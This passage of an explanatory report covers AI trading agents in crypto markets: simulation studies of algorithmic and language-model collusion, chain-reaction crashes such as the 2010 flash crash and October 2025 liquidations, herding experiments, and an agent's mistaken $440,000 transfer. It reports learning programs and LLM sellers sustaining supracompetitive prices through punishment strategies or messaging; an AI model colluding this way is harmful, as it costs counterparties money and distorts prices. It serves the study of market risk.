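The average profit index was 0.85 in that setting, and it stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 across a grid of 10,000 combinations of learning speed and exploration. To find out why prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for one period, then let it choose freely again. If both programs had been charging 1.78, the other cut its price to about 1.54 in the next period, almost regardless of the size of the first cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. Overall, the program forced to cut its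 price lost 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices further, as they would if they were punishing it. A system that simply drifted back to its resting point would not do that. Programs without memory, which cannot punish, earned little more than the competitive profit, as did programs that gave little weight to the future. In about half of the sessions, each program's final strategy was the best possible reply to the other's, and in the rest the loss from imperfect play was usually tiny. These high prices are therefore hard to dismiss as a mistake.

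### A market with informed traders

Traders usually cannot see who placed which order, and prices move for many reasons. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, asked whether Q-learning programs could still collude under these conditions. In their simulated market a new asset trades in each period, and its true value comes out at the end of the period. There are four kinds of participant:

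- Speculators know the asset's value in advance. Q-learning programs play this role.
- Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash.
- Information-insensitive investors ignore news about the asset. They buy when its price is below its long-run average value and sell when it is above, as a pension fund might when it buys more of a hedge because the hedge has become cheap.
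- A market maker sees the total order from speculators and noise traders, but not its parts, and sets a price. It tries to avoid both a large inventory and a price far from the true value.

The resulting price is v̄ + λy, where v̄ is the average value, y is the total order and λ is how far each unit moves the price. A speculator who buys x units of an asset worth v earns (v − price) × x. Buying more therefore earns more per dollar of price gap, but narrows the gap for everyone. With I speculators, the competitive order and the order that a cartel would choose for each member are

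competitive order = (v − v̄) / ((I + 1)λ)

cartel order = (v − v̄) / (2Iλ)

For example, suppose two speculators, A and B, know that the asset is worth $12 more than average. Each unit they order moves the price by one cent, and there happen to be no noise orders.

| | A buys | B buys | Price rises by | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 | 400 | $8.00 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
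| Both hold back | 300 | 300 | $6.00 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Only A cheats | 450 | 300 | $7.50 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

Both speculators earn more if they both trade less, but each can gain $225 by cheating, at the other's expense. Collusion also leaves the price further from the asset's true value. The price closes $8 of the $12 gap under competition but only $6 under the cartel, so whoever sells to the speculators gets $2 less per unit.

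### Punishment triggered by prices

B cannot see A's order, but it learns the asset's value and price, so it can detect that the price rose by $7.50 instead of $6. If noise orders rarely exceed 20 units, they rarely shift the price by more than 20 cents, and A's cheating stands out. If noise orders often run to several hundred units, B cannot tell from a rise of $7.50 whether A cheated.

In theory, traders can collude by holding back as long as prices move moderately and trading aggressively for a while after a suspiciously large move. Dou and colleagues found that the programs learned something very close to this when there was little noise and there were many information-insensitive investors. The profit index was about 0.75. That sounds like a lot, but the programs earned only about 10 per cent more than under competition, because in this market even a perfect cartel does not earn much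 more. (In the example, its members earn 12.5 per cent more.)

The main test resembled Calvano's forced price cut. After the programs had settled down, the researchers added an unexpected noise order that pushed the price in the same direction as the speculators' own trades. An order of 0.25 per cent of a speculator's usual size brought no reaction on average. When the order was 2.5 per cent or more, both programs traded more aggressively in the next period, by about the same amount whether the shock was medium or very large, and slightly more aggressively than usual in the period after that. The programs could not distinguish the noise order from cheating by the other speculator, so they punished it, as the theory predicts. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' observations, the profit index fell to zero, which is strong evidence that the reaction to prices was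 sustaining the profits.

Dou and colleagues also explain how programs with no information about their rivals can arrive at such a strategy. Early on, when rivals trade at random, bold orders earn the most, so every program starts to place more of them. Once all the programs trade boldly, profits fall towards the competitive level. Through random experiments, the programs then learn that cautious orders do better, but only after periods of moderate price movement. When they all trade cautiously after such a period, the price again moves moderately, and the pattern repeats. After a large price move, bold orders still look best, so the programs return to them.

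This cannot work if there are few information-insensitive investors. The market maker then cares mostly about setting an accurate price and tries to work out the asset's value from the orders it receives. Speculators have to trade cautiously to conceal what they know, so the price no longer clearly shows how much each of them traded.

### A shared learning mistake

Under heavy noise, the programs did not react to unexpected price moves, yet they still earned well above the competitive profit because they had learned to be too cautious.

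Suppose a bold order is really worth 10 on average and a cautious one 9. If a lucky noise order makes the bold one look worth 12, the program keeps choosing it, and further experience brings the estimate back to 10. If an unlucky noise order makes it look worth 8, the program switches to the cautious order and rarely tries the bold one again, so the estimate stays too low. This happens more with bold orders because they are larger, and so gain or lose more when noise moves the price. All the programs therefore learn to favor cautious orders, and since each benefits when the others hold back, they all make more money. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

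| | Price-triggered punishment | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| When it appears | Little noise and many information-insensitive investors | Much noise, or few such investors |
| Effect of more noise | Less collusion | More collusion |
| Effect of more speculators | Less collusion | Less collusion |
| Effect of valuing future profit more | More collusion | Little change |

With many information-insensitive investors, profits are therefore highest when noise is very low or very high. Under either mechanism, a higher profit index goes with less accurate prices and a less liquid market, meaning one that absorbs orders less easily.

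The learning bias does not meet the definition at the start of this section, because no trader punishes another. Dou and colleagues use a broader definition, which requires only that traders earn more than the competitive profit and that each could gain for a time by trading more, at the others' expense. They acknowledge that Calvano and colleagues might not call the learning bias collusion. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word because, he argues, collusion means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues deny that there is one. The objection is fair as a point about ordinary and legal language, but it does not affect the finding that the programs earned more and prices became less accurate.

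The distinction matters more for how long the profits would last, because a newcomer that trades aggressively can exploit a learning mistake without facing retaliation. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) ran Q-learning programs in a similar trading market and forced one of them to trade more aggressively for one period. The rival did not react, and the cheater gained 23 per cent of a period's competitive profit. Programs that counted only current-period profit, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, held back even more. The restraint disappeared when the researchers changed the learning rule so that programs also updated their estimates for orders they had not placed. Tran and Yu's market has no information-insensitive investors, so Dou and colleagues' theory predicts a learning bias there, and the experiment does not show whether price-triggered punishment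 would survive the same test. The test did detect punishment in a pricing market like Calvano's, where the rival cut its price by 1.3 times as much as the cheater had.

### What language models do

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), language models set prices, which stayed above the competitive level. According to Tran and Yu, the study's evidence for punishment comes from how closely one firm's price followed its rival's earlier price, what the models wrote about their plans, and restarting the models with different plans inserted into their notes.

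Tran and Yu regard this evidence as incomplete. A seller that only maximises today's profit will still follow a rival's price cut part of the way, by 29 to 44 cents for each dollar of the cut in their market. A model's written reasoning may also differ from what drives its choices. They therefore made two copies of a running market with the same random draws, forced one agent to cut its price in one copy, and compared what the rival did in each.

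Of nine untrained language-model setups in the pricing market, only one punished the cheater more than a seller maximising today's profit would. That setup used GPT-5.2, and only two of its eight sessions had looked like a cartel. Most agents that wrote about price wars never started one. In the trading market, GPT-5.5 traded at close to the competitive level. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, looked very competitive when there was little noise trading and more restrained than a cartel when there was a lot. Neither competition nor collusion explains this difference, because increasing noise trading in that market only changes the unit in which traders measure their orders. The model followed a fixed rule that ignored the size of the market.

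Training changed this, but the result depended on the training partner. Tran and Yu trained small models by trial and error in the pricing market. A model that trained against copies of itself learned to add a fixed markup and ignore its rival. One that trained against a program that always copied the model's last price learned to keep prices high, because the program would match any cut, but it never learned to punish. One that trained against a habitual cheater learned to match the cheater's cuts.

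Two copies of the model trained against the copying program earned almost the full monopoly profit, and so did two copies of the model trained against the cheater. Only the second pair punished price cuts, and a 10 per cent cut was unprofitable in just four of nine training runs. Cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable. The profit index was almost the same for both pairs, although either seller in the first pair could have undercut the other at no risk. The models had 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so stronger ones may learn more complicated punishments.

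Agents that can talk to each other may be able to collude without learning to. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal et al., 2025) tested language-model sellers in a simulated market where buyers and sellers both post offers. According to a summary in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), the sellers colluded more when they could message each other directly, some models were more inclined to collude than others, and instructions about urgency or oversight changed their behaviour. *Institutional AI* (2026), however, describes an earlier experiment in which language-model firms with a lasting memory divided several product markets among themselves without communicating.

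Language models can also fail to compete for simpler reasons than collusion. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that markets of language-model traders approached the competitive outcome less reliably than markets of people. An agent that misjudges what others will pay may keep its price too high, which could look like collusion to anyone who sees only the price.

### Would it happen outside a simulation?

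An obvious objection is that training takes too long. In a typical setting, Calvano's programs needed about 850,000 periods to reach stable behavior, which would take 118 days at one decision per Ethereum block. Dou's programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods, which would take at least seven and a half years at the same rate. At one decision per millisecond, Dou's programs would need between six hours and a year and a half, but they would lose money on bad random trades throughout.

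Firms can avoid these costs by training in a simulated market first, as Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do. But collusion does not transfer easily from one partner to another. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. As the programs adapted, it recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Programs that firms trained separately might therefore learn to collude once they trade in the same market, if that market stays stable for long enough.

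Another objection is that programs can appear to collude because they have explored too little, as Abada and Lambin argue in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023). This is essentially what happens in Dou's noisy markets. It explains Calvano's results less well, because profits there tended to be highest when programs explored a lot, and the programs demonstrably punished cheating.

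The simulations also feature only a few, very similar players. In Calvano's experiments, the profit index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four, partly because the programs had more to learn. Extra exploration raised the three-seller index to about 0.75. Making one seller's costs a quarter of the other's reduced the two-seller index only from 0.85 to 0.71. All the sellers used the same kind of learning program, and Calvano and colleagues suggest that collusion may be harder when the programs differ. Similar players are a realistic assumption for language-model agents, since many run on the same few models.

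The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which Assad, Clark and colleagues studied in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They could not observe which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set their prices. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. This pattern fits collusion better than demand prediction, which should help a station whatever its rival uses. But without access to the programs, the researchers could not make one program cut its price and see whether the rival program would punish the cut.

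The German study makes it more plausible that commercial pricing software can weaken competition, but it gives little indication of how often this would happen in token markets. A petrol station has a handful of local rivals, customers who cannot easily go elsewhere, and a product whose wholesale cost is known, and opening a new station takes a lot of time and money. A token, by contrast, trades on many exchanges at once, and a new trader needs only an address and some capital.

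### Do public blockchains help or hinder collusion?

Allen and colleagues list collusion between trading agents among the risks of combining AI with crypto. None of the experiments above took place on a live blockchain, so any answer has to combine their results with what is known about how crypto markets work.

A public ledger makes some forms of cheating easier to detect. In the example, B has to infer from the price that A bought too much. On Ethereum, B could look up A's completed swap and see 450 units instead of 300, however much noise there was. Dou and colleagues found that price-triggered collusion became stronger when the programs' memory included past orders or a longer price history. A liquidity pool also resembles their market with many information-insensitive investors, because its price responds mechanically to orders and no market maker estimates the asset's value.

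But anyone can create a new address for free. A could bu 300 units from a known address and another 150 from a new one, and B couldn't tell whether A or a stranger had made the second purchase. Private channels and sealed bids also hide orders until the block is complete, so a rival can punish cheating only afterwards. The minimum raises that Daian and colleagues saw depended on bots seeing each other's bids, and sealed bids have largely replaced those auctions.

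Smart contracts could let cartel members share profits, which Calvano's learning programs could not do. When those simulated sellers had different costs, their profit fell partly because the lower-cost seller had no way to compensate the other for selling less. On a blockchain, members of a cartel could put their money into a shared contract that places one order for all of them and divides the profit by a fixed formula, so no member would have to trust another to pay. Such a contract would be an explicit agreement, though, and investigators could find its code and payments on the public ledger. It also could not stop a member from trading separately through another address.

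The main obstacle to collusion is the entry of new traders. Suppose a third trader, C, also learns that the asset is worth $12 more than average, while A and B are still buying 300 units each. C's best order is also 300 units. The price then rises by $9, and each trader earns $900, the same as if all three had competed, so one well-informed outsider removes the entire gain from collusion. In Calvano's experiments, a seller that entered and left at random reduced the profit index to below 0.6 and made cheating profitable in many cases. Those experiments involved one known entrant that stayed for at least 1,000 periods on average, whereas anyone can enter a liquidity pool at any time.

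But C has to know what A and B know and act as fast as they do. Few traders have the connections and private order flow that the best positions require, even though anyone can create an address. A few firms dominate both block building and arbitrage with outside markets. They face the same few rivals thousands of times a day, so their situation is much closer to Calvano's and Dou's simulations than an open pool is. Scale and good connections also explain this concentration, so it is not evidence that the firms collude.

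The ledger alone cannot show whether trading algorithms are colluding, because it records what traders did and not how they would have responded if a rival had started competing harder. Researchers could look for accidental versions of the forced price cut, such as a day when one firm's software failed or a newcomer suddenly bid much higher. They could then check whether the other traders retaliated and later returned to their old behaviour.

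## Could many AI agents trading at once destabilise a market?

Traders can move a price together without colluding, or even knowing about each other. If many agents have instructions to sell once a price drops too far, one fall can set off sales that cause a larger fall. Most of the evidence on such chain reactions comes from human traders and fixed-rule programs, because language-model agents have not traded for long.

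### From one sale to a crash

Take the background section's pool again, with 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, no fees and, for now, no buyers from outside. The product of the two reserves stays at 2 billion, so after someone sells s ETH to the pool, its price is

price = 2,000,000,000 / (1,000 + s)²

A sale of 20 ETH lowers the price from 2,000 to 1,922 USDC. Suppose ten agents each hold 20 ETH and have instructions to sell if the price drops below 1,950. All ten sell, and the price ends near 1,344. The first sale alone would have lowered the price by 4 per cent, but with the agents' sales it falls by 33 per cent. The agents receive an average of about 1,607 USDC per ETH, far less than the 1,950 at which their owners wanted to sell.

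If the agents' thresholds are instead 150 apart, at 1,950, 1,800, 1,650 and so on, the first sale triggers only one agent. That agent's sale lowers the price to about 1,849, which is above the next threshold, so the selling stops. A chain continues only while each sale moves the price past the next seller's threshold. With thresholds 70 apart, six agents sell and the price falls to about 1,539. The selling then stops because each sale of 20 ETH moves the price less as the pool fills up with ether.

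A lender or exchange liquidates a borrower's position when the price reaches a set threshold, whether or not the borrower wants to sell. If many borrowers bought at similar prices with similar leverage, their thresholds will be close together.

Outside buyers can stop the chain of sales. If ether still sells for 2,000 USDC elsewhere, an arbitrage bot can pay the pool 39,216 USDC for 20 ETH right after the first sale, then sell it elsewhere for 40,000. The pool's price returns to 2,000 USDC, and agents that check it a minute later have no reason to sell. Even if all ten have sold, buyers can restore the price by paying 360,656 USDC for the 220 ETH that the pool took in. They gain 79,344 USDC before fees, nearly all of it at the agents' expense. But buyers will do this only if they have the money and trust the outside price. If ether is falling everywhere, the pool's price may be right, and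 a buyer who buys too early loses money.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The main indices were already down more than 4 per cent that afternoon when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent in minutes, according to a joint report by two regulators, the SEC and the CFTC. Preliminary figures from the SEC (2010) show the S&P 500, an index of large companies, down 8.58 per cent at its low.

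According to the regulators' account quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual-fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (S&P 500 futures) worth about $4.1 billion at 2:32 p.m., when prices were swinging and buyers were scarce. Mother Jones (2010) identified the seller as Waddell & Reed Financial. The firm's program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

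A rule like that can make a program sell more simply because other programs are trading with each other. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less, at first bought some of the contracts being sold, then passed contracts among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official count that in 14 seconds these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. A program that sells 9 per cent of recent volume would sell about 2,400 more contracts in response to those 27,000, although hardly any new buyers had appeared.

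By 2:45:28, standing offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of that morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. Some individual shares kept falling, partly because small investors had left automatic orders to sell at a set loss. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40.

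Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade, with account identities, for that day and the three days before. The high-frequency traders reacted to price changes during the crash much as they had on the other days. The combined net position of these traders and the slower market makers never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so the two groups could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the fast traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of others who wanted to trade immediately.

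People decided to make the sale and chose the program's settings. Automation made the selling fast and insensitive to price, but an automatic pause helped end it. Some of this is disputed. The data company Nanex argued that the seller never sent orders that would execute immediately, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders would. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in the statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

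### Knight Capital

In August 2012, a software mistake at a single firm, Knight Capital, disturbed the prices of dozens of stocks. The firm handled roughly a tenth of trading in American stocks. The SEC describes the incident in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained old code called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the function that counted how many shares Power Peg had traded, and never retested the old code. In July 2012, it installed new code that reused the flag that turned on Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. On 1 August, orders that reached that server turned on Power Peg, which no longer detected when an order was complete and kept trading.

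In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight unintentionally bought $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made over half of all trades and the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

The human response also failed. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. During the incident, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, so orders sent to those servers activated Power Peg too. The SEC (2013) noted that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

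Knight's loss came from one faulty program with access to billions of dollars, not from a chain reaction among traders. The program had no ability to learn. A faulty update to software that thousands of AI agents share could have a similar effect if their combined funds were large and their individual limits loose. A hard cap on Knight's total position, enforced before each order went out, would have kept the loss much smaller.

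### The liquidations of October 2025

The record crypto crash began on Friday 10 October 2025, after President Trump announced a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese imports. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) dates its start to 20:50 UTC, after the American stock market had closed for the weekend. CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations* reports that bitcoin fell 14.5 per cent, from $122,574 to $104,783. Smaller coins fell further, and ATOM briefly dropped from $4 to a tenth of a cent on Binance.

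Traders had built up large leveraged positions in perpetual futures in the preceding weeks. A trader who bought bitcoin at the day's high with seven times leverage would have lost the entire deposit at the low. Coin Metrics' *The Great De-Leveraging* describes how exchanges' forced sales pushed prices lower and caused more forced sales, as in the pool example. Bloomberg's *Crypto’s Record Selloff Sparks Intrigue Over Who Got Wiped Out* (2025) put the value of the positions that exchanges closed at $19 billion, while Amberdata counted only $9.89 billion in 14 hours, including $6.93 billion within 40 minutes. These positions were much larger than the deposits their owners lost. SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds* counted at least 1.6 million liquidated accounts.

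Some positions lost value too fast for ordinary liquidation. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) illustrates the problem with the example of a trader who deposits $1,000 to open a $10,000 position. The exchange plans to close the position after a 9 per cent fall, while $100 of the deposit is left. If the price drops 12 per cent before the exchange can sell, the trader loses $1,200, which is $200 more than the deposit. The exchange first draws on an insurance fund to cover the shortfall. If the fund runs out, the exchange closes other traders' profitable positions and uses part of their profit to cover what remains, a process called auto-deleveraging.

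On Hyperliquid, the exchange that hosted Alpha Arena, auto-deleveraging closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. Chitra estimates that the exchange took $45.0 million to $51.7 million more from winning traders than it needed to. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) puts the day's total at $2.05 billion for 75 coins. Forced closure can also hurt a careful trader. Someone who owns ether and has an equal bet against it loses nothing when ether falls. If the exchange closes that bet during a crash, their ether is no longer protected and they may sell it.

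The causes remain in dispute. Most accounts start with the tariff news, but Munene reports in *Stablecoin Glitch and Liquidity Strain Spark Broad Crypto Market Downturn* that the investor Tom Lee blamed a faulty price feed. Lee said that a large exchange briefly priced a dollar stablecoin at about 65 cents. At that price, a trader who had deposited 10,000 of these coins as collateral would have had only $6,500, and could have been liquidated without making a bad bet. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) also describes the event as a collateral failure. These explanations are compatible, since a price error does more damage when leveraged traders are already close to their limits.

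Automated liquidation clearly deepened the fall, but it did not cause the tariff news or the leverage. No published explanation names language-model agents as a cause, and they did not exist at the time of the two earlier crashes. A small contribution from them would be hard to detect. *Where does the criticality live?* notes that Binance no longer publishes records of individual liquidations, so its analysis had to infer forced selling from other data.

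*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* compares seven crypto crashes. Before some of them, prices had become slower to recover from small disturbances, a pattern that physicists and ecologists associate with systems close to an abrupt change. This warning sign was absent before the October 2025 crash.

### Do AI agents trade alike?

Whether agents would make such a chain more likely depends on how similarly they react. In Lopez-Lira's simulated stock market, language models played traders with different strategies, such as looking for shares trading below their value, following trends, or offering to both buy and sell. The agents submitted orders in rounds, and an order book matched buyers with sellers as on an exchange. The agents stuck to their instructions even when this lost money. The market could develop bubbles, or prices could react too little to news, depending on the mix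 of strategies.

One sample decision shows how agents might reach the same conclusion. The agent expected a yearly dividend of $1.40 and used an interest rate of 5 per cent, so it valued the share at 1.40 / 0.05, or $28. The price was $29, and it offered to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50. Any agent that uses this textbook formula with the same numbers will get $28 and lean towards selling. Lopez-Lira warns that agents built on similar models may respond alike and amplify instability. *Academic warns of systemic risk from AI-powered trading* reports that he told European regulators of "very strange, correlated trading behaviour". But in his simulation, agents with different instructions traded differently even on the same model, which suggests that varying the instructions could help.

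Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, tested language models in an experiment where human traders are known to produce bubbles even though they are told what the asset is worth. The models traded closer to that value and did not reliably produce large bubbles. Their strategies also varied less than people's. *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025) notes that some of these markets consisted of 20 copies of one model with the same prompt. The same survey describes TwinMarket, a simulation whose agents read news and each other's posts. Rumours could spread among these agents, and they did produce booms and crashes. Agents may therefore trade more steadily when they know what an asset is worth than when they have to work it out from what others say. Memecoins, which have no earnings to value, are closer to the second case.

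### The Federal Reserve experiment

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested for herding, which they define as ignoring one's own information to follow other traders. Herding can be sensible. Suppose each trader gets a private hint about whether an asset is good or bad, and each hint is right 70 per cent of the time. The first two traders get good hints and buy, but the third gets a bad one. Given all three hints, the asset still has a 70 per cent chance of being good, so the third trader should buy too if the price is fixed at its fair starting level. The fourth trader then faces the same situation, because the third purchase revealed nothing. A long line of traders can therefore follow two early hints that may both be wrong, which is called an information cascade.

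One study repeated an earlier trading experiment with four language models in place of the 32 finance professionals. Prices moved as participants traded. The models based their decisions on their private hints in 61 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. Cascades accounted for up to 9 per cent of the models' decisions and about 20 per cent of the professionals'. When the models ignored their hints, they tended to trade against the trend. They relied on their hints too much and missed profits they could have made by learning from others' trades. With extra guidance on maximising profit, they ignored their hints when that was profitable, but remained reluctant to follow the crowd.

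This is good evidence that those models did not copy other traders, but agents can act alike without copying. Traders in the experiment received separate hints. If a thousand agents instead use the same model to interpret the same headline, they can all sell even though each relies on its own interpretation. Hansen and Lee distinguish this from herding and leave it to other research.

Another of their results suggests how many agents could make the same mistake. The models did about as well when green stood for good news and red for bad as they did with neutral colours, but they made very few rational decisions when the researchers swapped green and red. Every agent on the same model could have such a quirk, and an owner who tested one agent might never notice it. The study used models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, which are several generations old, so newer ones may handle the swap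 better and have other quirks.

### Why a little similarity matters

Agents need not be identical to cause trouble. Suppose 100 agents each have a 10 per cent chance of selling after a piece of bad news. On average ten will sell. The standard deviation of the number of sellers is

√(N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ])

where N is the number of agents, p is each one's chance of selling, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' decisions. If they decide independently, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is 3. With a correlation of just 0.1 it is 9.9, and if all of them always do the same it is 30.

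In this example, each agent has 2 ETH to trade in the pool, and a bad day is one when the number of sellers is two standard deviations above average. If the agents act independently, about 16 of them sell on a bad day, and their 32 ETH pushes the price down to 1,878. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.1, about 30 sell, and their 60 ETH pushes the price down to 1,780. The average day is the same in both cases, so an owner or regulator who looked only at ordinary days would not see the difference.

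Nobody has measured this correlation across the agents that trade on live crypto markets. The agents in the fleet that Barton and colleagues ran bet on a rise more often than human traders did, which hints at such a correlation. But those agents shared one company's software as well as similar models, and the market may have looked more attractive to buyers when they opened their positions. When Wang ran the same model repeatedly, randomness alone made the copies differ somewhat.

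Agents that rely on the same model provider can also all stop at once. If the provider has an outage during a crash, agents that would have bought cheap ether or added collateral to a loan cannot act, while fixed-rule liquidation bots, which do not need the model, would keep running. A sudden lack of trading can be as harmful as a rush to sell. Vidler describes a simulation in which making language-model agents slightly reluctant to trade stopped trading completely.

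### How serious is the risk?

Danielsson and Uthemann argued in 2024 that AI is likely to make crises more intense because it reacts to shocks so quickly. In the same year, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, warned that widespread use of AI could make firms' models more alike and their trades more correlated. Both assessments, which Hansen and Lee summarise, are about the financial system as a whole and rest more on reasoning than on observed crashes caused by AI. By June 2026, Hansen and Lee (2026) had opened a talk at a conference on systemic risk by raising the worry about correlated trading. According to Coinlive, the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, has issued a warning about crypto platforms rather than AI, citing October 2025 as an example of chain reactions under high leverage and opaque structures.

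Speed can also help stabilise a market. If prices fall too far, a program can detect it and buy within seconds, and the E-mini began to recover just after a five-second pause. Speed shortens a crash if some fast traders buy what others are selling, but if they all sell, it leaves less time for slower buyers to arrive. Current language-model agents are not especially fast. At the pace of Alpha Arena, an agent would have made only four to six decisions during Hyperliquid's 12 minutes of auto-deleveraging.

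Agents could also steady a market by reliably doing routine work. An agent that monitors a loan overnight can add collateral before the loan reaches its liquidation level, even if its owner is asleep. Agents with different goals would have different thresholds for selling. An agent that holds ether for ten years and one that trades by the hour have little reason to sell at the same moment.

The agents' trading volumes are also small. Chitra puts trading in perpetual futures on centralised exchanges at nearly $58.5 trillion in 2024, or about $160 billion a day. The first DX fleet traded less than $1 million a day, and even a hundred such fleets would have been a tiny part of a market that size. But the agents' size relative to the particular market they trade in matters more. The ten agents in the pool example started with $400,000 of ether between them and cut the price by a third. Agents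 that crowd into the same small token could crash its price long before they could threaten bitcoin.

Wright, in *October’s crash shows crypto has come of age*, treats the October 2025 crash as a stress test that the market broadly passed, since it did not lead to a wider collapse like that of 2022. Wright works for LMAX Group, which runs exchanges and benefits from confidence in them. Most venues did keep operating, which gives the argument some support, but they did so partly by closing profitable traders' positions. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) also notes that the sell-off continued into December.

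### Why DeFi is more exposed

Stock exchanges close at night and halt trading after extreme price moves, but crypto markets trade around the clock and, as FTI Consulting points out, lack automatic halts. A smart contract can include a pause, but its designers have to add one and decide who may use it. Pausing one pool still leaves traders free to sell in others, and pausing a lending protocol stops liquidations that may be needed to keep it solvent.

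A bank can give a troubled borrower more time, but a lending contract lets any bot liquidate a loan as soon as the oracle's price crosses the limit, even if the price is a mistake or the forced sale would make things worse. Chitra notes that Hyperliquid dealt with earlier manipulation through emergency measures, which would have been nearly impossible in a fully decentralised system. However, such a system has some protection because it usually has to require more collateral from traders it cannot identify. Early decentralised exchanges for perpetual futures could hardly offer more than five times leverage, while some centralised ones offer 125 times, at which a price move of 0.8 per cent against the trader uses up the deposit.

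DeFi contracts also depend on each other, so trouble in one can spread to others automatically. Suppose ten borrowers each have the loan from the background section, a debt of 12,000 USDC backed by 10 ETH, and the lender takes its ETH price from the pool. The ten agents' sales lower that price to 1,344, below the liquidation level of 1,500. Bots repay half of each loan, receive about 47 ETH in total and sell it to the same pool, lowering the price to about 1,246. Each loan is still over its limit, so the bots can repeat the process.

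A fall in this one pool would not trigger the liquidations at a lender that uses prices from many markets, but a fall everywhere, as in October 2025, still would. The same ether can also support several contracts at once. A depositor may receive a token representing a claim on the ether, borrow against it elsewhere, and use the loan to buy more ether. If the price falls, one forced sale can reduce the value of the collateral in the next contract, and bots can carry out several of these steps in the same block. A borrower, or an agent acting for one, might have only the 12 seconds before the next block to add collateral.

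## How do AI agents lose the funds they control?

An AI agent can lose its owner's money even when prices barely move. It may make a mistake, someone may deceive it, or someone may bypass it by taking its private key or its operator's control panel. Flaws in the contracts it uses are a separate danger. The remedies depend on the cause. A model that can't be tricked can still lose all its funds to someone who steals its key, and storing the key in sealed hardware doesn't prevent the agent from sending the wrong amount.

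All these losses cost more where payments cannot be reversed. Tokens sent by mistake come back only if the recipient agrees, and if a fraudster talks the agent into a payment, no bank can hold or refund it. A stolen key is worse than a stolen bank password because nobody can cancel the private key of an ordinary address. The owner has to move the funds before the thief does.

Fast settlement also leaves less time to notice a bad transaction. In Crypto Valley Journal's *New research highlights security risks as AI agents shift to execution* (2026), the exchange Bitget writes that traditional markets take one or two days to settle a trade, which leaves time for a manual review, while blockchain payments settle in seconds. On Ethereum, the sender cannot cancel a payment while waiting for it to become final.

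### A mistaken gift: Lobstar Wilde

In February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger tokens with a market value of about $440,000 instead of the intended $310 or so. The agent's creator, Nik Pash, who works at OpenAI, had given it $50,000 in SOL (the currency of the Solana blockchain), an account on X and access to trading tools. Strangers then created a memecoin called LOBSTAR and gave the agent's wallet 5 per cent of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sending it to people who begged for money in replies to its posts.

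In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (writing as pashpashpash) traces the loss to a software crash. One tool name in the conversation exceeded a 200-character limit, so the model's provider rejected every further request and Pash had to start a new session. The agent's notes on disk survived, but the wallet's balance had appeared only in the lost conversation. The agent read the old logs and picked up the habit of making gifts, but didn't learn that it already held about 52 million tokens. When a user asked for 4 SOL to treat his uncle's tetanus, the agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR, checked the balance only afterwards, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent all of it. Subtracting the balance before the purchase from the balance after it would have given the right amount.

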